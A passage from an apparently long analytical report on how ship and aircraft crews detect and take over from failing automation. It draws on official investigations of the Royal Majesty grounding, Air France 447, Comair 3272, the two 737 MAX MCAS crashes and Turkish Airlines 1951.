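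The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had more than a day to notice that their automation had failed, whereas the crew of Flight 401 had less than five minutes. The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, at 22:25 on 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

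The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a cable that had separated from the ship's GPS antenna. The signal first cut out 52 minutes after departure, returned briefly, and was permanently lost by 13:12 on 9 June.

The GPS receiver then switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This method does not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. A steady east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off course at about half a nautical mile an hour, which is hard to notice in any one hour but adds up to about 17 miles in 33 hours.

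Several signals could have exposed the change of mode or the drift that followed.

| Possible signal | Why it did not alert the officers |
|---|---|
| Chirps from the GPS receiver | They lasted one second in total, and the receiver was at the chart table behind the main console |
| "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's screen | They stayed there until the grounding, but in very small letters |
| External alarm | The receiver had a connection for one, but the installer had not used it |
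| An "invalid" marker in the data sent to the autopilot | The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check the marker |
| The autopilot's own position alarm | It compared two estimates that shared the same error |
| Depth alarm | It was set at zero, as it would be in harbour, instead of the usual three metres |

Degani explains the fourth row in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*. The receiver sent the autopilot a stream of messages, each giving a time, a latitude, a longitude and the word "valid" or "invalid". When the cable failed, the last word changed to "invalid" but the message otherwise kept its usual form. The autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose designers assumed that any device identifying itself as a GPS would send either satellite positions or nothing usable. The receiver therefore announced its failure, but the autopilot did not check for the word "invalid".

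In the fifth row, the two copies are not really separate. The autopilot made a dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now doing the same calculation from the same compass and speed readings. After ten hours, both estimates could be five miles wrong and still agree almost perfectly. The check could catch a GPS position that jumped about, but not one that was now calculated the same way as the autopilot's estimate.

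The NTSB called this a "silent" failure mode. That term fits the GPS receiver, but the autopilot and the radar map were using a false position, so the receiver's silent failure had made the wider system actively wrong.

### What the ship's officers could have noticed

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the plots were bound to agree with the radar map and did not provide an independent check.

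The ship also had an independent system, Loran-C, which calculated its position from land-based radio signals and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to believe because, by Degani's account, the ship was already about 14 miles off its route. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the systems.

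At about 18:45, by bad luck, the chief officer saw a radar target exactly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was a different buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun stopped him from identifying it by eye, and he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance.

The second officer, who took over at 20:00, had more evidence that the ship was off course. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. The NTSB estimated that a correctly set depth alarm could have alerted him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

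Here too, outsiders saw the problem. Portuguese-speaking fishermen realised that a cruise ship was heading for the shoals and called it by radio in English, giving its position. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond. The calls did not sound urgent, and the position was about 17 miles from where he thought he was, so he would naturally have assumed they were for another ship.

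About five minutes before the grounding, the ship veered suddenly and the second officer took over the steering. The captain ran to the bridge, saw Nantucket on the radar and ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. As with Flight 401, the correction was simple, but the crew noticed the problem too late to make it.

### Available or observable?

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, but it also cited poor training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. Its finding on Flight 401 was narrower, citing only the crew's failure to monitor and what had distracted them.

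Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, reconstruct the voyage from the crew's point of view and find that account still too hard on the officers. They distinguish data that hindsight shows was available from data that people could observe at the time. The letters "DR" were on the screen for the whole voyage, but they were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, on a receiver behind a curtain. The officers went there to copy a latitude and a longitude, and those figures looked normal. So it is misleading to say that they paid no attention to the display, since reading positions from it was their job.

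The brevity of the chirps and the distance to the receiver are enough to explain why the crew missed them. Lützhöft and Dekker also suggest that the bustle of departure drowned them out, but this is less convincing because the harbour pilot had left the ship about 20 minutes before the first interruption.

Their distinction works well for the GPS screen but less well for the last two hours. White water ahead of the ship was much easier to notice than a small symbol on a screen behind a curtain. By then the effects of the failure were visible, and the second officer explained them away or ignored them because the map looked right. Better feedback from the GPS would probably have prevented the grounding, but so would acting on the lookouts' reports.

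The NTSB recommended that critical alarms keep sounding until someone silenced them, and that ships' systems compare independent position sources and alert the crew when they disagreed. It also called for formal training and for watch officers to check positions against landmarks and soundings. The autopilot's manufacturer had already warned in its instructions that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that performed faultlessly, and had proposed that a later stage of automation do the supervising instead.

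### Failures that never reach a report

Both accidents show that a crew can miss a silent failure until it is too late, even with working instruments and plenty of time. They can't show how often this happens, because when a crew notices and corrects the failure, there is usually no accident and so no accident report.

Crash reports alone don't show how often crews catch a silent failure. Suppose an autopilot silently drops altitude hold on 1,000 flights and crews catch it in time on 990 of them, a 99 percent success rate. Investigators will have ten crashes to study, and in every one the crew will have missed the failure. They would have the same ten reports if the autopilot had failed on 20 flights and crews had caught it on only half of them.

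Because of the same gap, accident reports alone can't show that silent failures are harder to catch than announced ones. That would require knowing how many of each occurred, including those that crews dealt with and forgot.

The two reports describe a few successful interventions by the crews. Flight 401's crew corrected a 100-foot loss less than five minutes before the crash, which is known only because investigators later read the flight recorder. The Royal Majesty's officers had often dealt with brief losses of good GPS data, which they called "chopping". The radar map jumped about, the position alarm usually sounded, and the officers changed the autopilot's mode until the signal recovered. These episodes became known through testimony after the grounding.

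Chopping also shows how alarms that work can leave a crew unprepared for a failure without one. The NTSB found that the officers had come to depend on the position alarm to tell them when the GPS was unreliable, as it generally had in their experience. Four months before the accident, the company had moved the antenna to reduce the chopping. The crew complained much less after that, but the cable now lay loose on the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. Nobody established why the cable came apart. A list of accidents would include only the silent failure, not the earlier ones with alarms that had taught the crew what to expect.

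A single accident also cannot show which change would have prevented it. The FAA admits that nobody knows whether a flashing amber light would have saved Flight 401. The night was dark, the crew were busy, the chime was short and the autopilot was in an unfamiliar mode, so the effects of these conditions can't be separated.

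## Accident reports: automation that disconnected with a warning

On the night of 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, disconnected over the Atlantic. An alarm sounded and one of the pilots said, "I have the controls". Unlike the crew of Flight 401, these pilots knew at once that the automation had stopped. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

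Searchers raised the flight recorders from the seabed two years later, and the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, used them to reconstruct the flight. Its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives enough detail to follow the takeover stage by stage.

### How ice switched off the autopilot

An airliner calculates its speed from two pressures. Forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air. If ice crystals enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them, the two measured pressures move closer together and the calculated speed drops sharply. In one example from the BEA, an A330 flying at 272 knots would display 97. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

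The A330 has three separate systems for measuring airspeed, and its computers reject a reading that disagrees with the other two. That protection failed on Flight 447 when all three readings fell within about four seconds of one another, probably because ice blocked their probes. The autopilot disconnected, and soon after, so did the automatic throttle.

By engineering standards, the autopilot failed well because it disconnected instead of flying on false speed readings. The disconnection triggered a distinctive "cavalry charge" sound, a red message and a warning light.

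The false speeds also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. An A330 normally flies under control rules called normal law, which keep it from stalling even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. When the speeds disagree, the computers switch to alternate law, which has a stall warning but no such protection, so a pull on the stick that would be safe under normal law can stall the aircraft.

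### From the alarm to the stall

Eight minutes before the disconnection, the captain had left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat was flying, and the copilot in the left seat was monitoring.

| Time | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | Autopilot disconnects and the pilot flying takes the controls |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | Monitoring pilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
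| 2:10:36 | 31 | Left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 2:10:49 | 44 | Nose comes back down to about 6 degrees, with the roll under control |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | Stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | Captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:11:45 | 100 | Stall warning stops |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | Impact |

The crew detected the failure in about a second and partly identified it. Within 11 seconds the monitoring pilot recognised that the speed readings had been lost, and then mentioned alternate law. But neither pilot connected the lost readings with the procedure for them, which is to switch off the remaining automatic aids, set a recommended thrust and hold the nose about 5 degrees up.

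The pilot flying moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost about 50 knots. According to a simulation by the investigators, it would have rolled gradually if he had done nothing, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. Only a small correction was needed, and most of the danger came from how he tried to make it.

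The crew came close to recovering. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. After 44 seconds the nose was much lower, the roll was under control and the left-hand speed display was correct. Two seconds later the stall warning began, and the pilot flying applied full thrust and raised the nose again. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then fell.

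About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed displays agreed, so the original fault had cleared little more than a minute after it began. The crew now faced a stall, which needed a different correction, and the BEA concluded that they never diagnosed it.

### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning on the A330 consists of a voice repeating "stall", a cricket-like sound and a light. It depends on angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to work. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid to prevent false alarms, and the warning cannot sound.

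On Flight 447 this rule silenced the warning after 54 seconds, when the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was deeply stalled. About half a minute later the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the first step in recovering from a stall. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot relying on the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

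The recordings don't show whether he drew that conclusion. The warning came back ten times before the impact, twice coinciding with a nose-up input, so the pattern was not consistently backwards.

Ice had probably already affected the stall warning in the first 15 seconds, when it sounded twice for less than a second each time. The BEA calculated that the second warning should have lasted about two seconds longer and that a third should have followed. False speed readings had probably raised the angle at which the warning sounded. Part of the stall warning therefore failed silently, even though the autopilot's failure was announced.

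The flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer, also gave misleading guidance. The bars disappeared when the speeds disagreed but returned automatically whenever two speeds matched, because the crew had not switched the system off. For about ten seconds, starting 21 seconds after the disconnection, the flight director was in a mode set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, when the aircraft was already climbing too steeply. The recordings don't show whether the pilot flying was following the bars.

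### Why the correction failed

*The Final Chapter*, a Flying magazine article on the investigation, reported that almost all the events leading to the crash were associated with crew training and expectations. The BEA's summary of the causes lists six events in sequence, starting with the inconsistent speeds. The other five are things the crew did or failed to do. The BEA's report also describes the conditions that made those errors more likely.

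Surprise mainly affects identification in this account. The investigation's human-factors group, which included pilots, a doctor and a cognitive scientist, argued that people respond to their mental picture of a situation. An event that doesn't fit may force them to rebuild that picture, which is slow and takes attention. Before the disconnection, the copilots were concerned with turbulence and whether they could climb above the cloud.

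The report discusses startle mostly as a training problem. It summarises the views of an international working group that wanted exercises to surprise and startle pilots so that they could learn how to react. Startle in the narrow sense could explain the first abrupt stick movements. It is a poor explanation for nose-up inputs a minute or more later, although stress that began with the startle may have lasted that long.

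Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous six months. But the human-factors group thought that crews had to be able to carry out the immediate actions by reflex, without first understanding the problem, and one exercise is unlikely to build that reflex.

The displays did not make the problem easy to identify. The false speeds had led to the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law, and the monitoring pilot read out the messages about both in what the BEA called "a disorganized manner". The cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack, although the stall warning depended on it. At cruising speed, the normal angle was only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggered the warning.

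The human-factors group also cited research showing that people under heavy workload can fail to take in an alarm, particularly when it seems to conflict with what they see. A crew whose speed displays have just failed has some reason to doubt the next warning too. A pilot may also mistake a stall warning for a sign of excessive speed. In 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 with iced-up probes thought they were flying too fast when the warning sounded. They tried to slow down, and the aircraft stalled.

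Coordination between the two copilots also broke down. The monitoring pilot recognised the change in flight path late, and when he pointed it out, the pilot flying did not correct it enough. At 92 seconds the monitoring pilot took over the controls, but the pilot flying took them back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned five seconds later, after the aircraft had stalled. The BEA made recommendations on training, cockpit design and how a captain should hand over to a relief pilot.

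### The same failure on other flights

The investigators compared Flight 447 with 13 other flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable speed readings at cruising altitude. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and on 12 the control law changed to alternate for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of valid speed lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on Flight 447's left-hand display. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flight limits, and every crew got the autopilot back. Altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, although five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet.

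The 13 crews succeeded, but the BEA found no sign in the recordings or the pilots' accounts that any of them had applied the procedure. Four crews did not correctly identify the situation, including two who thought the angle-of-attack readings were inconsistent. The pilots generally gave priority to the flight path, either by keeping the aircraft at its cruising attitude or by descending.

A crew could get through this failure without fully identifying it, which complicates the division of a takeover into detection, identification and correction. An aircraft in steady flight will stay close to its path for a while if nobody disturbs it, whatever the speed displays show.

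Accounts from 17 crews who had met similar conditions, including two from the 13 flights, make the Air France crew look less unusual. Many found the situation hard to analyse, and few used the procedure. Some pilots did not think it applied, because its French title refers to "doubtful" airspeed and they had no doubt that the speeds were wrong. The crews noticed the stall warning, but many considered it inconsistent with the rest of the situation.

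The closest match to the start of Flight 447 was probably an A330 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. Over the next four minutes the nose reached 13 degrees up, and the crew responded to repeated stall warnings by pushing it down hard. The aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The investigators had no report from the crew, so this was not one of the 13 flights.

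One crew in 14 is not a reliable failure rate, because the BEA selected flights for which it had both recordings and crew reports, which excludes crashes that killed the crew. It also left out several known events because it had too little information about them. Even within the sample, the turbulence ranged from light to strong, and the speed readings were wrong for different lengths of time.

The comparison shows that crews could handle this announced failure even without the right diagnosis, so the loss of speed and the disconnection alone don't explain the crash. But all 13 flights involved much the same failure and alarm, so they can't show how crews would have done without the alarm.

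### An alarm after the time had run out

The pilots of Comair Flight 3272 had far less time than the Air France crew. On 9 January 1997, their twin-propeller Embraer 120 was descending towards Detroit in cloud with the autopilot on. The autopilot disconnected with three chimes and a spoken warning. The aircraft crashed 16 seconds later, killing all 29 people on board.

According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), ice began to reduce the aircraft's performance four and a half to five minutes before the disconnection. The ice was probably a thin, rough layer, perhaps too faint for the pilots to see. They were descending, turning and slowing on a controller's instructions, so small changes in how the aircraft flew would have been hard to notice. They also accepted an instruction to slow to 150 knots but did not extend the flaps, which reduced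 their margin above a stall.

When the autopilot began a left turn, the aircraft kept rolling beyond the intended bank, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to counter the roll. This is the masking that Bainbridge described. Pilots flying by hand would have felt the growing force, but with the autopilot on they could only have seen the wheel turned right while the aircraft banked left. The NTSB judged this cue too subtle and brief, especially because the captain was pointing out the low speed at the time.

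The autopilot disconnected at 45 degrees of bank, as its designers intended, but this also removed the force holding back the roll. In less than two seconds the control wheel swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left, and the bank increased to about 140 degrees, nearly upside down. The pilots responded within a second but could not regain control. The stick shaker gave no useful warning of the stall either, because it was set for a wing without ice.

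The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a summary of the accident, describes a loss of control that followed the automatic disconnection, but the failure began earlier. In this report's terms, it was silent for several minutes and announced for the last 16 seconds, by an alarm about the autopilot rather than the ice. The time available to the crew had been shrinking since the ice began to affect the flight. Classifying accidents only by whether an alarm sounded would group this one with the announced failures and leave out the silent stage, when the crew could most easily have prevented it.

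The pilots of Westair Flight 7233, flying a similar aircraft, recovered from an icing incident. They felt a shudder and switched off the autopilot themselves before the aircraft reached an unusual attitude. It rolled from side to side and strayed 600 feet below its assigned altitude. The NTSB considered the sudden disconnection on the Comair flight an essential difference between the two events. Another difference was that the Westair crew said they had switched on the wing de-icing system, which the Comair crew had not.

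Flight 3272 had no alarm for a bank steeper than the autopilot could command but still below 45 degrees. In the mode the crew were using, the autopilot could command no more than about 27 degrees, so a bank well beyond that was a sign of trouble. The ground-proximity system had a "bank angle" alert, but it worked only above 50 degrees. Its manufacturer had raised the threshold from 40 degrees because the FAA feared too many nuisance warnings during training.

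The manufacturer told investigators that it could fairly easily set a lower threshold, such as 30 degrees, that applied only while the autopilot was on. The NTSB recommended an alert whenever an aircraft exceeded the autopilot's normal limits. It also wanted pilots of propeller-driven airliners to fly by hand whenever the anti-icing systems were on. On Flight 3272, an alert at 30 degrees would have sounded about eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected. Simulator tests indicated that the crew could still have prevented the loss of control in that time by reducing the angle of attack.

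## Accident reports: automation that kept acting wrongly

On the Air France and Comair flights, the autopilot had disconnected before the pilots lost control. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, an automated function called MCAS, which lowers the nose by moving the stabilizer on the tail, kept pushing the nose down almost until the aircraft crashed, while the crews struggled against it. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

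### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled near a stall. Boeing needed MCAS partly so that the MAX would handle like its predecessor and pilots could switch without simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the Lion Air crash.

MCAS acted on the aircraft's trim, the stabilizer setting that lets a pilot hold the nose steady without constantly pushing or pulling. In its original form it worked like this:

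1. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side.
2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the reading passed a threshold, the computer moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. One activation could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
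3. Once the reading fell far enough, the computer moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels.
5. Using those switches also reset MCAS. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS activated again from wherever the stabilizer now was.

If the sensor is working correctly, lowering the nose brings the reading down and the sequence ends at step 3. On Flight 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. At one point it showed the wing meeting the air at 18 degrees while the right sensor showed minus 3. The aircraft was already descending, but the false reading could still trigger more nose-down trim.

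Two other features made MCAS hard to override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column cut off any nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to work when a pilot was pulling the nose up. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches also moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so pilots needed longer to reverse a movement than MCAS took to make it. KNKT calculated that two full activations without correction were enough to move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. In Dekker and Woods's terms, MCAS was strong, silent and difficult to direct.

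### Lion Air Flight 610

The faulty sensor was a replacement that an engineer had fitted the day before. A US repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it.

The captain's stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and about nine seconds later the first officer called out that the airspeed readings disagreed. MCAS first activated about two minutes into the flight, when the flaps finished retracting, and pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

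The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so this kept it from activating for more than two and a half minutes. Nothing suggests that the crew knew the flaps were the reason. They then raised the flaps, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS started again at once.

In the next five minutes or so it activated 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. He then asked the first officer, who had spent those minutes on a checklist, to take over, but did not mention the trimming. KNKT could not determine whether the captain was unaware of how much he was trimming, was too busy to explain, or assumed that the first officer would see the need to keep doing it.

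The table shows what happened after the handover. The trim scale runs from 0 to about 17, and lower numbers mean more nose-down.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Event | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | First officer says, "I have control" | 5.4 |
| 54 | MCAS activates for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 46 | First officer trims nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 39 | MCAS activates for 3 seconds and he trims for 1 | 2.9 |
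| 35 | He trims for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS activates for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 18 | He trims for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 11 | MCAS activates for 4 seconds | 0.3 |
| 8 | He trims for 2 seconds, with the aircraft falling at over 10,000 feet a minute | Not given |
| 1 | MCAS activates again | Not given |

The first officer said twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to a controller, replied that it was OK. The first officer also pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force (about 46 kilograms). US rules allow designers to count on no more than 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull.

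He pressed the right switch, but for only about ten seconds in total, while MCAS ran for more than 20. According to KNKT, a crew could get out of this situation in three ways. They could leave the electric trim switches alone so that MCAS did not reset, hold the switches long enough to restore the trim fully each time, or shut off the electric trim with two cutout switches behind the thrust levers. Short presses, a natural response for someone who doesn't know about the reset, allowed MCAS to activate again without fully undoing its previous trim change.

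### Alerts that pointed elsewhere

The crew of Flight 610 faced several warnings from the start. Besides the stick shaker and the messages about airspeed and altitude, a take-off configuration warning sounded briefly as the aircraft left the ground, and lights came on for the automatic brakes and for the system that makes the control column feel heavier at speed. At one point a recorded voice announced "airspeed low" while both pilots' displays showed more than 300 knots.

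A single false sensor reading could produce most of this, but none of the alerts mentioned the sensor or the stabilizer. The captain reasonably treated it as an airspeed problem and asked for the immediate actions for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not carry them out and took well over three minutes to find the checklist.

The checklist would probably not have helped much. One step asks the crew to compare airspeeds once the aircraft is steady and in trim, but MCAS made it impossible to reach that state. The crew were also supposed to distrust a speed that was off by more than 20 knots, but the two pilots' displays differed by only about 15.

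The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, seeking an independent source. But the altitude on a controller's screen comes from the aircraft's own equipment, so, like the Royal Majesty's hourly plots, it was not an independent check. The controller did not treat a flight control problem as an emergency and gave the crew eight heading changes. Pilots who flew a reconstruction in Boeing's engineering simulator said the radio calls added significantly to their workload.

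An "AOA DISAGREE" alert would have come closer to identifying the cause, but the Lion Air aircraft did not show it. Boeing intended every MAX to show the alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about a fifth of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

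This alert would have identified the sensor but not MCAS, which neither the manuals nor the training mentioned, and the alert's checklist gave the crew nothing to do. It might have helped more on the ground. KNKT thought the previous crew would most likely have reported it, and the maintenance procedure for it includes checking the sensor's values.

The most direct sign of the problem was the trim wheel beside each pilot, which turns whenever the stabilizer moves. KNKT suspected that the stick shaker's noise drowned out the sound of the wheel.

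### The same aircraft the day before

A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening, with the same false reading and alerts. The stick shaker ran for about 96 minutes, but the crew landed safely.

The captain compared his display with the first officer's, decided that his own was wrong, and handed over control. He then checked both displays against the standby instrument, which confirmed that his was wrong. An off-duty pilot sitting behind them pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold. The captain then noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down a few seconds later, and he set the cutout switches.

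A few minutes later he switched the electric trim back on. The nose-down movement returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Switching the trim on and off gave him better evidence of the problem than any of the alerts had.

But he had not worked out what was wrong. In his report he guessed that the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer, was running the wrong way because of the difference in speeds. Like the crews who got through lost airspeed readings without a full diagnosis, he only needed to know enough to choose the right switch.

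Even so, it took the crew three minutes and 40 seconds, during which the automation activated 12 times. They also had advantages that the next crew lacked. An engineer had told them about the replaced sensor, an extra person was watching, and the pilot with the good instruments was flying. One success and one failure aren't enough to show which of these mattered most.

The solution did not reach the next crew. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and the feel-pressure light, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. The switches were returned to normal after landing. Maintenance staff worked on the airspeed and altitude system and released the aircraft. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the earlier trouble before Flight 610 took off.

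### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Pilots knew more about this failure by the time Flight 302 took off. In November 2018, the FAA had ordered an addition to the MAX flight manual describing repeated nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. The procedure was to set the stabilizer trim cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there.

The NTSB summarizes the sequence of events from the preliminary accident report. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The stick shaker and the disagreement alerts followed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. About five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

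The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently set them. They had found the right control and stopped MCAS sooner than the crew in Indonesia had. But the switches disconnect the pilots' electric trim as well as the automatic trim, so the stabilizer stayed where it was and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level.

The crew could in principle still turn the trim wheels by hand, but according to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, they found that manual trim was not working. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that thrust remained at its take-off setting. That matters because the air presses harder on the tail at higher speeds, making the wheels harder to turn.

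The recorder shows two brief nose-up movements by electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that somebody had switched the trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft pitched down.

A crew facing MCAS therefore had to identify the stabilizer as the problem, stop its movement, and undo the movement that had already occurred. Cutting out the electric trim stopped MCAS but also removed the easiest way to undo its effects, so the safest sequence was to trim back fully and then cut out the electric trim, all within the five-second pauses.

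Investigators still disagree about Flight 302. The final report from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs in response to the false reading. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after the bureau left them out of the report, arguing that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The NTSB (2023) later objected to several other findings. The BEA also published separate comments, according to Flightradar24.

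These positions are partly compatible. MCAS could have caused the dive, and the crew's handling of thrust and trim could help explain why they did not recover. The sequence of events above holds either way, but any claim about how well the pilots performed depends on resolving the disagreement.

### False stall warnings without MCAS

KNKT reproduces a Boeing list that helps in judging whether the alerts alone would have brought these aircraft down. It covers 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a stick shaker activated. The crew returned to the departure airport on 21 of them, diverted on three and continued on five. The record does not show what the crew decided on the remaining flight.

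Only one of the 30 flights was on a MAX, the Lion Air flight from Denpasar. The others were on older models without MCAS, mostly 737s, and KNKT attributes most of the 737 cases around take-off to angle-of-attack sensor failures. So crews had repeatedly dealt with a bad sensor and a persistent false stall warning. When the bad sensor also controlled MCAS, two of the three flights crashed.

This comparison is the best evidence in the accident reports that the automation's wrong action did harm beyond the confusion, but it is rough. Some of the earlier warnings began at high altitude or late in the flight, and those crews may have faced fewer other alerts. The list also leaves out Flight 610, so it may not have been designed to include crashes.

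### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. The NTSB's 2019 recommendation report lists four assumptions that Boeing made, in line with FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal flight controls.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls.
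- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing tested its assessment with pilots in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabilizer directly, as MCAS would have. The engineers did not simulate a false sensor reading, so there was no stick shaker or disagreement message. The pilots had to deal with a moving trim wheel, a heavier column and a dropping nose, with little to distract them.

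Boeing classified the hazard in normal flight as "major", the category below "hazardous". According to KNKT, a hazardous failure must have less than a one-in-10-million chance of happening, which generally means using two sensors. For a major failure, Boeing could rely on a single sensor and did not have to do the more rigorous failure analyses. The expectation that pilots would take over therefore helped justify a design in which the failure of one sensor made takeover necessary.

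Boeing had followed guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. The captain of Flight 610 pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but he was responding to the force on the column. He did not use the trim switches until the ten-second movement had finished, and he never set the cutout switches. Three seconds was about right for how long a pilot would take to notice the effect, but it was badly wrong as an estimate of the time needed to identify the cause.

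KNKT and the NTSB describe one part of the testing differently. Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of movement and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. KNKT found that pilots had never tried the larger movement in the simulator during the hazard assessment. The NTSB says that Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a motion simulator after the change, and that the hazard classification stayed the same.

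The reports agree on the main weakness. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. It cited research in which competing alerts narrowed people's attention and delayed their responses, and it compared both accidents with Air France Flight 447. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included aircraft systems that show a crew the most urgent action when several alerts are active, and better methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

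That conclusion rests on three flights and earlier research, because no experiment had compared how pilots handled the MCAS fault with and without the other alerts. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the column. The first change uses the two-copy comparison from computer engineering. The other two limit the harm if MCAS still activates wrongly.

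### A quiet error on the approach to Amsterdam

The pilots could feel the effect of MCAS on the controls, but wrong action by automation can also be hard to notice. It was on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, another Boeing 737, which crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine people and injuring 120.

The left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, was showing minus 8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, responded by cutting power as if the aircraft were in the last moments of a landing. The autopilot kept following the approach path. Without enough power, an aircraft can stay on that path only by raising its nose and losing speed.

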